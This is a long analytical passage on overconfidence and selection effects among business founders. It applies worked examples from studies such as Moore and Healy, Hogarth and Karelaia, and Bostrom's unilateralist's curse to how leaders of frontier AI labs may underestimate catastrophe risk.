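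Protte's vote between a test and a lottery was a replication of one of the best-known findings of underplacement. In 2005 Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had groups of students vote on whether a bonus would go to the top half of the group in a vocabulary test or to each student who rolled a 4, 5 or 6 on a die. The test was easy for some groups and hard for others, and the money was real for some and hypothetical for others. Most students voted for the test in three of the four conditions, but most voted for the die when the test was hard and the money was real.

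Protte suspected that the two options were not comparable because the test always produced a fixed number of winners, whereas the dice lottery could produce many or few. He therefore ran the experiment online with the original lottery and with a new one that also fixed the number of winners. The change made no difference, and a large majority chose the test with either lottery, so neither version reproduced the underplacement.

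This is weak evidence against the idea that difficulty reliably makes people doubt their rank. Participants' expectations of their own and the group's performance predicted their votes, but so did their views about how bonuses should be awarded. Someone who thinks pay should reward performance may vote for the test without expecting to outperform the others. Success on the sample questions also mattered, so a few early results may be enough to shape how people expect to rank.

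### AI safety as a hard task

If making advanced AI safe is harder than lab leaders expected, Moore and Healy's theory implies that they will overestimate their chance of succeeding. They will all tend to err in the same direction because every lab faces the same difficulty. If five leaders agree that the problem is serious but solvable, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

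The theory also predicts that these leaders would not feel superior. Each would see the failures in their own lab clearly, know less about failures elsewhere, and so suspect that rivals are coping somewhat better. That belief would weaken the case for starting another lab for the sake of safety. But several founders have claimed that their labs would be safer than the others.

Vague standards could explain the difference. Labs have no agreed measure, like a quiz score, of whether they are handling a dangerous technology well. One leader can point to a published safety policy, another to a large research team and a third to a model that refuses harmful requests. If each lab judges itself by what it does best, a hard task can feel easy.

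Slow feedback could have the same effect. Labs find out quickly whether a chatbot insults its users, but they may not find out for years whether their methods would control a system much more capable than the people overseeing it. Suppose every lab's true score on the whole problem is 2 out of 10, but the parts with visible results have gone well enough to give each leader an impression of 8. With the same starting point and weights as before, a leader guesses 7.4 for their own lab and 6.5 for its rivals. With an accurate impression, they would have guessed 2.6 and 3.5. The misleading feedback turns underplacement into overplacement and increases the leader's overestimate of their own lab from 0.6 points to 5.4.

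Moore and Healy note that people are especially likely to think they are more honest than others, because honesty is common and hard to observe. This tendency is weaker for visible traits such as friendliness. Much of a lab's safety work is also hard for outsiders to observe, but secrecy alone would not make leaders overplace their labs. Poor information about rivals enlarges the gap between how leaders rate their own lab and how they rate others, in whichever direction it already runs, so a leader who thought safety was going badly would underplace their own lab even more.

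The absence of a catastrophe doesn't give lab leaders a good reason to feel superior either. A driver with a clean record can reasonably feel safer than average if some other drivers have crashed. But no lab has caused a global catastrophe, as every leader knows, so a clean record isn't evidence that one lab is more careful than another.

Some leaders say the problem is hard and still think their own lab is safer. They may have started with a low opinion of their rivals. If a leader initially expects 5 for their own lab and 3 for the others, and then gets an impression of 1, the guesses fall to 1.8 and 1.0, so the difficulty shrinks the lead from 2 to 0.8 but doesn't remove it. Leaders may also want to believe that founding the company was the right decision, and Moore and Healy say their theory does not cover such motives.

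Under this theory, leaders can err in either direction about world risk. Moore and Healy observe that people who overestimate a rare danger often still think they are less exposed to it than others. Smokers, for instance, overestimate their chance of lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers. Suppose a leader begins by assuming that any lab has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the true figure is 2%, the same weights give 5.6% for the leader's own lab and 11% for a rival, so the leader overestimates the danger but considers their own lab safer. If the true figure is 60%, the estimates are 52% and 40%, so the leader underestimates the danger and thinks the rival is safer. We would need to know the true risk to say which error a leader is making. Because nobody has observed such a catastrophe, the weight on evidence should be much lower than in a quiz, which leaves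 both estimates close to the leader's starting assumption.

Better information about rivals would correct only some of these errors. Moore and Small (2007) found that people make smaller mistakes about their rank when they get accurate information about how others performed. Lab leaders who could inspect one another's safety work might stop thinking that theirs was the best, but they could still overrate the chance that any lab's work was good enough.

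## What founders expect and what happens to their firms

Most of the experiments on overconfidence and entry used students with a few dollars at stake. People who have put their savings into a business have a stronger reason to judge their chances carefully, but they are often very optimistic. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. About half had invested at least $20,000, and the median owner worked 60 hours a week or more.

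In the survey, owners estimated the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Owners who gave 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Owners who gave 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Of the owners who were certain that they would succeed, about a third gave similar businesses no better than even odds.

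This looks like overplacement, and Benoît and Dubra's objection does little to explain it, because people who reason correctly should still be right about their chances on average. If these owners were typical, the odds they gave themselves should have averaged about the same as the odds they gave similar businesses, but they averaged 22 percentage points higher.

The owners were not quite typical, because the median owner had been in business for a year and the survey missed firms that had already closed. One study that Cooper and colleagues cite found that 34% of firms were gone after two years and 50% after five. If half of the two-year losses came in the first year, 83 of every 100 firms would survive that year, and 50 of those 83, or 60%, would reach five years. Surviving the first year therefore justifies some extra confidence, but not an average of 81%.

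Well-prepared owners were barely more confident than the others. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience with similar products and starting capital. Together, these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave themselves. Owners who had just started were as optimistic as those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

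The founders all answered the survey after they had gone into business. People tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that these founders had done so. The answers may therefore reflect how owning a business affects people more than why they went into business.

### Exit and failure

Whether 81% was too high depends on how many such businesses succeed. Cooper and colleagues compared the owners' answers with older studies, in which 50% to 71% of firms had closed or changed hands within about five years. But an owner who sells at a profit has not failed, and it is unclear how to count a firm that merges or changes its name. xAI has done both, and some of these studies might have recorded it as no longer existing.

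Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, cite a 2003 study by Brian Headd that separated closure from failure by asking owners how their business was doing when it closed. About half of firms closed within four years, and owners considered about two-thirds of those unsuccessful, so about one in three firms failed in that time.

If we count every exit as a failure, about 50% of firms succeed, and the owners in Cooper's survey overestimated their chances by about 31 percentage points. If we use Headd's figures, about 67% succeed and the overestimate falls to 14 points. Neither number is very reliable, because the survey did not define success or set a deadline for it, some firms fail after their fourth year, and a firm can survive for decades while disappointing its owner. The 22-point gap between the odds owners gave their own firms and the odds they gave similar firms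 is better evidence because it does not depend on exit rates.

### Forecasts and outcomes

We can avoid some of these problems by asking people for a specific forecast and later checking whether it came true. Arabsheibani and colleagues (2000) did this with a British household survey from 1990 to 1996, which asked people whether they expected their finances to improve or get worse. For every entrepreneur who expected their finances to get worse but saw them improve, 4.6 expected them to improve but saw them get worse. The ratio for employees was 2.9. Entrepreneurs were more optimistic, but employees shared much of their optimism.

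Cassar (2010) found that Americans trying to start a business overestimated the chance that it would ever operate. Among those who started one, 62% overestimated their sales, but only 46% overestimated how many people they would employ in the first year.

*Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper by Dinlersoz and Ma, found the same split between getting started and what happens afterwards in a much larger study, which linked 17 million business applications to their outcomes. On average, applicants expected more employees than they ended up with, mainly because many expected to become employers and never did. But those who became employers as expected typically underestimated their first-year employment.

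Both results can hold at once. Suppose ten applicants each expect to employ five people. Five of them never hire anyone, and the other five each hire six. The group expected an average of five employees and got three, although everyone who hired had guessed too low. The average error across all founders can therefore be a poor guide to the errors of those who get a firm running, as the leaders of today's frontier labs all have.

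Very ambitious expectations seem less reliable. The Daily's *Scott Shane writes that entrepreneurs don't employ as many as they hope* reports that 17% of Americans founding a company expect to have at least 20 employees within five years, but only 2% reach that number. Dinlersoz and Ma likewise found that, among firms that became employers, actual employment rose by less than one employee for each additional employee the applicant expected.

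Some evidence also links confidence to worse results. Hogarth and Karelaia report that Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2007) found new entrepreneurs' businesses were less likely to survive in countries where entrepreneurs were more confident. We would expect this if confidence led weaker firms to enter, but countries differ in many other ways that affect survival.

### Founders and hired managers

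If founding a company requires unusual optimism, founders should be more optimistic than managers at existing ones. *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations* (Busenitz and Barney, 1997) compared 124 founders, who had started their firms an average of 1.7 years earlier, with 95 managers in large organisations, who each oversaw at least two functions, such as marketing and finance. The founders were more overconfident, meaning that they put too high a probability on being right, a measure that combines overestimation with overprecision. They were also more willing to generalise from a few observations.

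*Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations* made a rather lopsided comparison between founders who made plastics, electronics and instruments and managers at public companies with more than 10,000 employees. Busenitz and Barney controlled for several personal traits, but managers in a large bureaucracy also have more colleagues who can check their guesses.

More recent work suggests that founders are no more overconfident than managers. *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers* (Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof, 2025) surveyed 2,404 entrepreneurs, managers and employees, using financial incentives to measure overconfidence. Entrepreneurs and managers were equally likely to overestimate their abilities, and both groups did so more than employees. *Are entrepreneurs more optimistic and overconfident than managers* (Koudstaal, Sloof and Van Praag,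 2015) had reached the same conclusion, and also found that the average entrepreneur was no more optimistic than a successful manager. The two papers share an author and address nearly the same question, so we should not count them as independent confirmations.

Studies of chief executives have had mixed results. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders with hired chief executives at large American public companies. They concluded that founders were more overconfident, based partly on founders' more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors. They also looked at earnings forecasts, which we can check, and at when executives exercised their stock options, a decision that puts their own money at stake. These measures help because optimistic language could just be salesmanship.

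Researchers in Belgium found that founders were less likely than hired chief executives to exaggerate forecasts to their existing investors, according to Bdaily's *Founder CEOs less likely to exaggerate their forecasts to investors* (2021). Founders could still be too optimistic, because exaggerating means giving a higher number than you believe. A founder might sincerely expect too much and report it honestly, while a hired executive with a more accurate forecast might inflate it to impress the board.

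This evidence suggests that appointed leaders of AI labs, such as Kavukcuoglu and Pachocki, probably overrate themselves too, perhaps slightly less than founders do. We can't tell from the comparison between founders and managers whether overconfident people rise to these positions or the positions make people overconfident.

Founders seem to be less loss averse than managers, meaning that their dislike of a loss outweighs their enjoyment of an equal gain by less. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) tested 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. The entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than the managers did, but the two groups accepted similar risks when they made choices with real money. All three groups disliked unknown odds to a similar degree. The entrepreneurs stood out only in their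 lower loss aversion. A second experiment with 1,931 people found the same difference, including in a test that compared the price at which people would sell a bread tray with the price they would pay for one.

The sample included people who had inherited or taken over a firm, but the result held under stricter definitions of an entrepreneur. Koudstaal and colleagues could not tell whether low loss aversion leads people to become entrepreneurs or running a business lowers their loss aversion.

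Low loss aversion could lead someone to start a company despite poor odds, even if they judge those odds accurately. If lab founders have low loss aversion, they may also be more willing to accept a given chance of disaster than other people who make the same forecast. But this is speculative, because the Dutch entrepreneurs were risking small amounts of their own money, and an AI catastrophe would be a very different kind of loss.

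### Continuing after bad news

A founder who starts out too optimistic can still do well by changing course when the evidence is bad. In *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit*, Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) studied people who had asked a Canadian organisation to assess their inventions. About half of those it advised to stop kept spending time on their inventions, and a smaller share kept spending money. The advice was good, because very few of the worst-rated inventions ever reached the market.

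Someone who likes inventing may reasonably keep working on a hopeless project in the evenings. Spending more money on it is harder to justify, especially once they have sought expert advice and been told it will probably fail.

This kind of persistence may still produce useful discoveries. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, by Cooper Howes, Can Urgun and Mark Whitmeyer, presents a mathematical model of founders who pay to keep experimenting with a project. The project's quality rises and falls at random, and founders who stop keep the best version they have found. No project actually tends to improve, but every founder believes their own does. Each founder knows that the others believe the same about their own projects, and thinks they are mistaken.

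Founders in the model stop when the project has fallen too far below its best. The paper also lets founders care about their rank, but if they care only about the quality of what they find, the fall they will tolerate is

*d* = (σ² / 2μ) × ln(*c* / (*c* − μ)).

Here σ measures how much the project's quality fluctuates, *c* is the search cost per unit of time, and μ is the improvement per unit of time that the founder wrongly expects. As μ approaches zero, *d* approaches σ² / 2*c*, which is the best choice for a founder with accurate beliefs.

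The best version found has an average quality of *d*, and the search costs an average of *c* × *d*² / σ². Suppose that σ and *c* are both 1. A founder with accurate beliefs will tolerate a fall of 0.5, find something worth 0.5 on average, and spend an average of 0.25 on the search. A founder who expects the project to improve by 0.8 will tolerate a fall of about 1, find something worth about 1 on average, and spend an average of about 1. Overconfidence roughly doubles the average value of the discovery but reduces the founder's average profit from 0.25 to about zero.

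It has also made founders less equal. In this simplified version, the standard deviation of discoveries also equals *d*, so it doubles. Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer find that countries with more entrepreneurship do tend to be more unequal, even after adjusting for population and income per person. Many other things could produce that correlation, so it does not show that overconfidence is the cause.

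Other people may benefit from an overconfident founder's discoveries while the founder pays for the search. But in this model, a founder's search can harm others only by lowering other founders' rank, and bad news means only that the project is worth less than the founder hoped. An AI lab might instead learn that its models are hard to control, and a leader who was slow to act on that news would expose other people to the danger.

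### Reasons to found a company at poor odds

Some founders may know that they will probably fail but have good reasons to try anyway, most obviously the chance of a very large payoff. Someone who gives up $1 million in pay for a 5% chance of $50 million would gain $1.5 million on average. Nineteen out of 20 such founders would fail, even if all of them judged the odds correctly.

Others may want to work for themselves. Hamilton (2000), in *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?*, found that self-employed Americans typically earned less than they could have as employees, even after years in business. He suggested that many of them accepted lower pay to be their own boss.

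A third reason is that trying an idea may be the cheapest way to learn whether it works. Suppose a business would cost $100,000 to build and has a 5% chance of bringing in $1 million. Committing the full amount at the start would lose $50,000 on average. But if the first $10,000 reveals whether the business will work, the founder can stop there in the 95% of cases where it won't, and the venture is worth $35,500 on average. *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Manso, 2016) argues that studies of founders' earnings often miss this. Many people who try self-employment soon go back to a job, so comparing the earnings of founders and employees at a single moment understates the value of being able to try.

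These reasons can explain why people start firms that will probably close, why many founders earn little, and why so many leave early. High exit rates alone are therefore poor evidence of overconfidence. Hogarth and Karelaia add that some mistaken entry is inevitable whenever people judge their own skill imperfectly, even if they don't overrate it on average.

But wanting a large payoff doesn't explain why founders misjudge their odds. A founder who accepts a 5% chance of a fortune should still say the chance is 5%, yet a third of the owners in Cooper's study said they were certain to succeed. A love of independence also doesn't explain why most of the founders in Cassar's study sold less than they had predicted. The value of learning depends on stopping when the results are bad, so it can't easily explain why inventors kept spending money after an expert told them to quit.

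Founders may give high numbers in surveys to keep up their own morale or to impress other people. This may well explain some of the answers Cooper and colleagues received, since nobody paid the owners to be accurate. It is a less convincing explanation of the results Chochoiek and colleagues obtained with financial incentives.

### Whether lab founders resemble ordinary founders

None of these studies sampled founders of frontier AI labs. Nearly half of the businesses in the 1985 survey were in retail, and about 90% had fewer than ten employees. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, had reportedly raised $7 billion by August 2026, and its cofounder Ilya Sutskever had already cofounded OpenAI.

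Founders with strong technical records probably make more accurate forecasts, though not necessarily because they are better at forecasting. Cooper and colleagues noted that high-technology firms seemed much more likely to succeed than other new firms, and they also found that well-prepared owners gave themselves about the same odds as everyone else. Suppose one founder's true chance of success is 40% and another's is 70%, and both say 80%. The first overestimates by 40 percentage points and the second by 10. If AI lab founders are like the second founder, subtracting the average small-business owner's error from their forecasts would overcorrect.

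Investors may also affect how overconfident founders are. *Are some entrepreneurs more overconfident than others?* (2005) found that entrepreneurs' overconfidence varied with their age, how thoroughly their firms made decisions and whether they had outside equity funding. Investors who put billions into a lab can demand evidence and reject weak plans, but they also compete to fund confident founders, so it is unclear whether funding on this scale would reduce overconfidence or increase it.

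Success is also harder for lab founders than it was for Cooper's owners. A shop can succeed by staying open, but a lab founded to influence how AI develops has to reach the frontier and stay there, against rivals who also have excellent researchers and billions in capital. A brilliant record raises a founder's chance of building a valuable company much more than their chance of beating rivals with similar records. The study by Lee and colleagues suggests that founder optimism persists when companies become large.

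We should therefore expect lab leaders to overestimate their own success somewhat, but the small-business figures are a poor guide to how much, and an even poorer guide to how they judge risks to the world. In the survey by Chochoiek and colleagues, entrepreneurs and managers differed from employees much more in how they rated their own abilities than in how optimistic they were about the general economy. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a similar suggestion by Wu and Knott (2006) that entrepreneurs may judge market demand reasonably well but overestimate how well they will manage the business.

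If lab leaders follow this pattern, their forecasts of what AI systems will soon be able to do may be no more biased than other people's. We should be more sceptical when they predict that their own company will notice a dangerous model in time or hold back a profitable one, because whether that happens depends on how well they run the company.

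## How entry selects overestimates, and how to correct for it

The founders who looked too optimistic in surveys had already started a firm when they were asked. People who underrate their chances tend to stay out, so those who enter can be too optimistic as a group even if the population they come from is right on average. We can calculate the size of this selection effect from a few assumptions, which we can't do for a psychological bias.

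The best-known example comes from auctions. Suppose ten oil companies bid for the same drilling rights, and their estimates of the amount of oil are right on average. The highest bidder wins, and it has probably overestimated the oil. Economists call this the winner's curse, which Thaler (1988) covered in *The Winner's Curse*, part of a series of columns on findings that standard economics struggles to explain. Something similar happens without an auction when a company picks its most promising projects. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2022) cites later audits of oil projects, which typically found smaller reserves than companies had estimated when they chose the projects.

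### Fallible judgment without bias

Hogarth and Karelaia use a model of this kind to argue that imperfect judgment makes some mistaken entry inevitable. Each potential entrepreneur has a true level of skill and an estimate of it. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so on average people neither overestimate nor underestimate their skill. The correlation between skill and estimate measures how well people know their own ability. People enter if their estimate is high enough to make the venture seem worth its cost, and they succeed if their skill is above a cut-off set by the market.

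Hogarth and Karelaia simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each version of the model. The table shows the results for three markets when the correlation is 0.5 and entry is cheap.

| People skilled enough to succeed | People who enter | Entrants who overestimate their skill | Entrants' average overestimate, in standard deviations | Entrants who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 78.5% | 57.5% | 0.2 | 23.5% |
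| 31% | 11.3% | 83.1% | 0.9 | 35.0% |
| 16% | 1.4% | 92.7% | 1.3 | 37.5% |

In the whole population, exactly half of people overestimate their skill. Only people with very high estimates enter harder markets, and a larger share of those estimates are too high. In the hardest market, even the entrants who succeeded had overestimated themselves by 0.8 standard deviations on average. Frontier AI probably resembles the bottom row, because few labs can reach the frontier and their founders had little evidence beforehand of how well they would run a lab.

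Entrants can overestimate their skill even when the population underestimates its skill on average. When Hogarth and Karelaia lowered everyone's estimate by half a standard deviation, entrants in the two harder markets still overestimated their skill by 0.6 and 1.0 standard deviations.

Hogarth and Karelaia's model can explain why many founders fail, but not why entrants would lose money as a group, as Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers did. Hogarth and Karelaia count every entrant who fails as excess entry, but when the population is unbiased, the average entrant in their model makes money. This is because people enter only if they can expect a profit after allowing for how unreliable their estimate is.

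These entrepreneurs allow for the unreliability of their estimates when they decide whether to enter, but the paper measures overconfidence using the unadjusted estimates. If they gave their adjusted estimates in a survey, the average overestimate would disappear.

### Choosing among plans

Selection also affects which plan a founder chooses. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that people who choose the action they think most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they have overestimated.

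Suppose two founders are choosing between two methods of making AI safe, each of which actually has a 50% chance of working. The first founder gives method A a 60% chance and method B a 40% chance, and the second founder believes the reverse. Both are right on average across the two methods. But each chooses their favourite, overestimates its chance by 10 percentage points, and thinks the other founder has chosen the worse method.

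Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism leads people to overestimate their control over the outcome and the precision of their estimates. It also leads them to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside factors. The working paper *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) adds that two people's estimates of their own contributions to a result often total more than 100%, and that these biases make learning harder.

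The overestimate grows with the number of plans a person considers. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a choice between equally good options, where the errors in the estimates average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options turns out about 0.85 standard deviations worse than estimated, and the best-looking of 30 about 2 standard deviations worse. A lab leader who has compared many safety plans may therefore overestimate the chosen plan more than one who compared only a few, although a wider search will also find better plans if the plans differ in quality.

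Appointed leaders choose plans too, so this kind of selection should affect Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind as well as Amodei at Anthropic.

### When one person is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the logic of the winner's curse to people who care only about the common good. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will take it if they estimate that it does more good than harm. The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful action will go ahead if even one of them overestimates its value by enough.

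If *N* people make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*,

where *V* is the true value of the action and *F*(−*V*) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make it look worthwhile. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of acting. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Adding people makes their average estimate more accurate, but it makes the most favourable estimate worse, and the most favourable estimate decides what happens.

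One of the paper's possible examples resembles the reasoning of some lab founders. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he decided he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat's decision was a mistake.

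In the basic model, the action has the same value whoever takes it, and only the first person to act makes a difference. The model therefore fits the decision to start a dangerous line of research better than the decision to found a fifth AI lab, whose effect may depend on who runs it and on what the other four are doing.

People who know about the curse can allow for it by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation in real cases, so they also suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to a majority vote among those able to act.

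But selection may already bias such a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they decided earlier that acting was a bad idea and stopped preparing. A vote among the heads of AI labs would leave out researchers who never founded a lab because they thought it too dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped to offset this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* develops the objection. Whichever side is right about history, people who act alone will still tend to overestimate the value of what they do, even when it is worth doing.

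### A worked example

To see how large the effect could be for AI, suppose that the true chance of catastrophe is 20% and that many people are considering whether to found a lab. Their estimates of that chance centre on 20%, and each person founds a lab only if their own estimate is below 10%. These numbers are invented.

Probabilities can't fall below zero, so it is easier to work in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is about −1.386 for 20% and −2.197 for 10%. Let the estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds with a mean *μ* of −1.386 and a standard deviation *σ* of 1. The cut-off, measured in standard deviations from the mean, is

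*α* = (−2.197 + 1.386) / 1 = −0.811.

The share of a standard bell curve below this point, written Φ(*α*), is 0.2087, so about 21% of people qualify to enter. A bell curve with one end cut off is called a truncated normal distribution. When only the part below the cut-off remains, its mean is

*μ* − *σ* × φ(*α*) / Φ(*α*),

where φ(*α*) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, here 0.2872. The entrants' mean is therefore −1.386 − 0.2872 / 0.2087 = −2.762. Converting this back to a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^2.762), or 5.9%. If we average the entrants' probabilities directly instead of their log-odds, we get 6.4%.

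So although the population's average estimate of the risk is correct at 20%, the people who become founders think it is about 6%. If there are ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − (1 − 0.2087)^10, or about 90%.

Real candidates' estimates are correlated, because the candidates read the same research and talk to one another. If half the variance in their estimates comes from shared errors, the chance that at least one of ten enters falls to about 63%. The expected error of any one entrant stays the same, because sharing an error doesn't change how far that person's estimate can be from the truth.

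### Adding the error back

The average entrant's estimate is 1.376 too low in log-odds, so the simplest correction is to add 1.376 back, which raises the group's estimate from 5.9% to 20%. This assumes that the average estimate among everyone who considered founding a lab is right. If they all underestimated the danger, the corrected estimate would still be too low.

The example also treats every difference between people's estimates as error. In reality, some founders may give a low estimate because they know something others don't, such as the results of an unpublished experiment. Suppose that 20% is now the best estimate from public information, and that a share *r* of the variance in estimates comes from real private knowledge. If the knowledge and the errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the best estimate after hearing one founder's figure *x* is

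*μ* + *r* × (*x* − *μ*),

and the average selection error is (1 − *r*) × 1.376. If *r* is 0.5, we should correct the entrants' average from 5.9% to 11% instead of 20%. If *r* is 1, their low estimates reflect real knowledge and need no correction.

Applying the same average correction to everyone can be wrong for individual founders. The table compares adding back the average error with using the formula above when *r* is 0.5.

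| Founder's estimate | After adding the average error | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 16% | 14% |
| 6% | 11% | 11% |
| 2% | 4% | 7% |

Adding the average error to every founder's estimate overcorrects an estimate of 9% and undercorrects one of 2%, because an extreme estimate is likely to contain a larger error than a moderate one.

Antler and Bachi show that decision makers who correct their estimates by the average past error can become steadily more cautious. In their example, an entrepreneur chooses among projects that cost 0.4 and are equally likely to bring in any amount from 0 to 1. Half of the revenue estimates are exactly right, and the other half are random numbers. If the entrepreneur accepts every project with an estimate above 0.4, the accepted projects have an average estimate of 0.7 but an average revenue of only 0.6. After noticing this gap of 0.1, the entrepreneur raises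 the required estimate by the same amount, to 0.5.

But the stricter rule selects higher estimates, which increases the gap to 0.125, so the entrepreneur raises the requirement again. The requirement eventually settles at about 0.53. Someone who understood how the estimates worked would accept anything above 0.3, because a low estimate might also be one of the random numbers. An investor or regulator who kept adjusting founders' claims by the latest average error could make the same mistake.

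### Founders who have already adjusted

Selection causes no error on average if founders start from a correct prior (the estimate they would make without their private evidence) and have already allowed for the unreliability of their own judgment. Suppose a founder's first impression is that the risk is 5%, and *r* is again 0.5. A founder who knows *r* should move the estimate halfway from 5% to the prior of 20%, measured in log-odds, which gives 10.3%. That is above the cut-off, so the founder stays out.

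If everyone did this, about 5% of people would enter instead of 21%. The entrants would estimate the risk at about 8% on average, which would be right on average given what they knew. Adjusting their estimates for selection error would make the estimates less accurate.

The prior matters as much as the adjustment towards it. Founders who move their estimates towards 5%, when public evidence supports 20%, will still underestimate the risk. They would also need to correct the prior, and we can't calculate the size of that correction from the number who entered.

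### Changing the cut-off and the spread

The size of the correction depends heavily on the cut-off for entry and the spread of estimates, and nobody has measured either for AI founders. The table keeps the true risk at 20% and again treats all differences between estimates as error.

| Cut-off for entry | Standard deviation | People who enter | Entrants' average estimate | Average error in log-odds | Chance that at least one of ten enters |
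|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 6% | 3% | 1.99 | 46% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 8% | 1.02 | 42% |
| 10% | 1 | 21% | 6% | 1.38 | 90% |
| 10% | 2 | 34% | 3% | 2.15 | 98% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.80 | 99.9% |

A stricter cut-off keeps most people out, but those who still enter underestimate the risk by more. If the true risk were 20% and people would build only when they thought it was below 5%, fewer than half of groups of ten people would produce a founder, and the average founder would put the risk at 3%.

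More disagreement increases both entry and error. People disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the selection effect could be large if low estimates lead people to found labs. But some of the disagreement may reflect differences in knowledge, and we can't tell how much from the spread alone.

We would also need to know the beliefs of people who decided against founding a lab. A survey of AI researchers is a poor substitute, since most of them never had the money or opportunity to start one.

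### Counting the same error twice

Psychological bias can add to the effect of selection. In an experiment in *Entrepreneurial failure* (Artinger and Powell, 2016), random errors explained 60% of excess entry. Random errors alone should produce too little entry about as often as too much, but excess entry was more common. Participants' confidence helped to explain the rest of the excess. Excess entry was greatest in small, risky markets.

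A bias measured among founders usually already includes the selection effect. Suppose a study finds that past founders underestimated risks by 1.4 in log-odds on average. Applying this correction to our entrants, who estimate the risk at 5.9%, raises the estimate to about 20%. Adding another 1.376 for selection would raise it to 50%, but this would correct for selection twice, because the study measured only people who had already entered.

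Even with separate estimates of bias and selection, we can't simply add them to get the entrants' total error. Suppose everyone, including those who stay out, underestimates the risk by 0.5 in log-odds. With the same 10% cut-off, the share who enter rises from 21% to 38%. But the entrants' average estimate falls only from 5.9% to 5.3%, and their total error rises only from 1.38 to 1.51, because many of the new entrants are just below the cut-off. A bias shared by the whole population can therefore greatly increase the number of founders while barely changing how optimistic the average founder seems.

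Chwolka and Raith prove that overconfidence can make a person more likely to enter a market without being characteristic of entrants. For example, suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 are overconfident. If half of them start firms and a quarter of the other 900 do, there will be 50 overconfident founders and 225 others, so only 18% of founders will be overconfident.

Chen, Croson and colleagues argue in *The impact of learning and overconfidence on entrepreneurial entry and exit* that people may enter too often and persist too long because they are still learning about their prospects, and that researchers have been too quick to blame behavioural bias. If so, part of the founders' error that remains after correcting for selection may not be due to overconfidence.

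### Founders who state a high risk and enter anyway

The correction in the worked example assumes people entered because they thought the risk was low. It doesn't apply to a founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and starts a lab anyway. Adding 1.376 to that founder's log-odds would give 57%, but they entered without passing the 10% cut-off, so there is no reason to think the filter made their estimate too low.

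Selection might even have made the risk estimate too high. Some people may found a lab because they think AI is so dangerous that somebody careful needs to build it. Suppose people enter only if they put the risk above 20%, with the same true risk and spread of estimates as before. The average entrant would then put the risk at about 36%, and we would have to correct that estimate downwards.

For such founders, entry probably depends more on their judgment of their own lab's effect. Suppose one more lab would raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and people's estimates of this effect centre on the true figure with a standard deviation of 1 point. If people enter when they think their lab would lower the risk, 16% will do so. On average, these entrants will believe that their lab lowers the risk by about half a point, so they will be wrong by about 1.5 points, even though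 they could all be right about how dangerous AI is.

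## Belief in control over the hazard

A founder who thinks AI is dangerous and starts a lab anyway usually believes that the lab can reduce the danger. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied people's tendency to overrate their own influence, mostly with lotteries and dice. This research is hard to apply to AI because nobody can influence a fair lottery, whereas developers clearly do influence how their AI systems behave.

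### Langer's lottery tickets

Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) reported six studies in which people bet on games of chance made to resemble tests of skill. In one, they cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. They bet more against the nervous opponent, although nervousness has no effect on which card a person draws.

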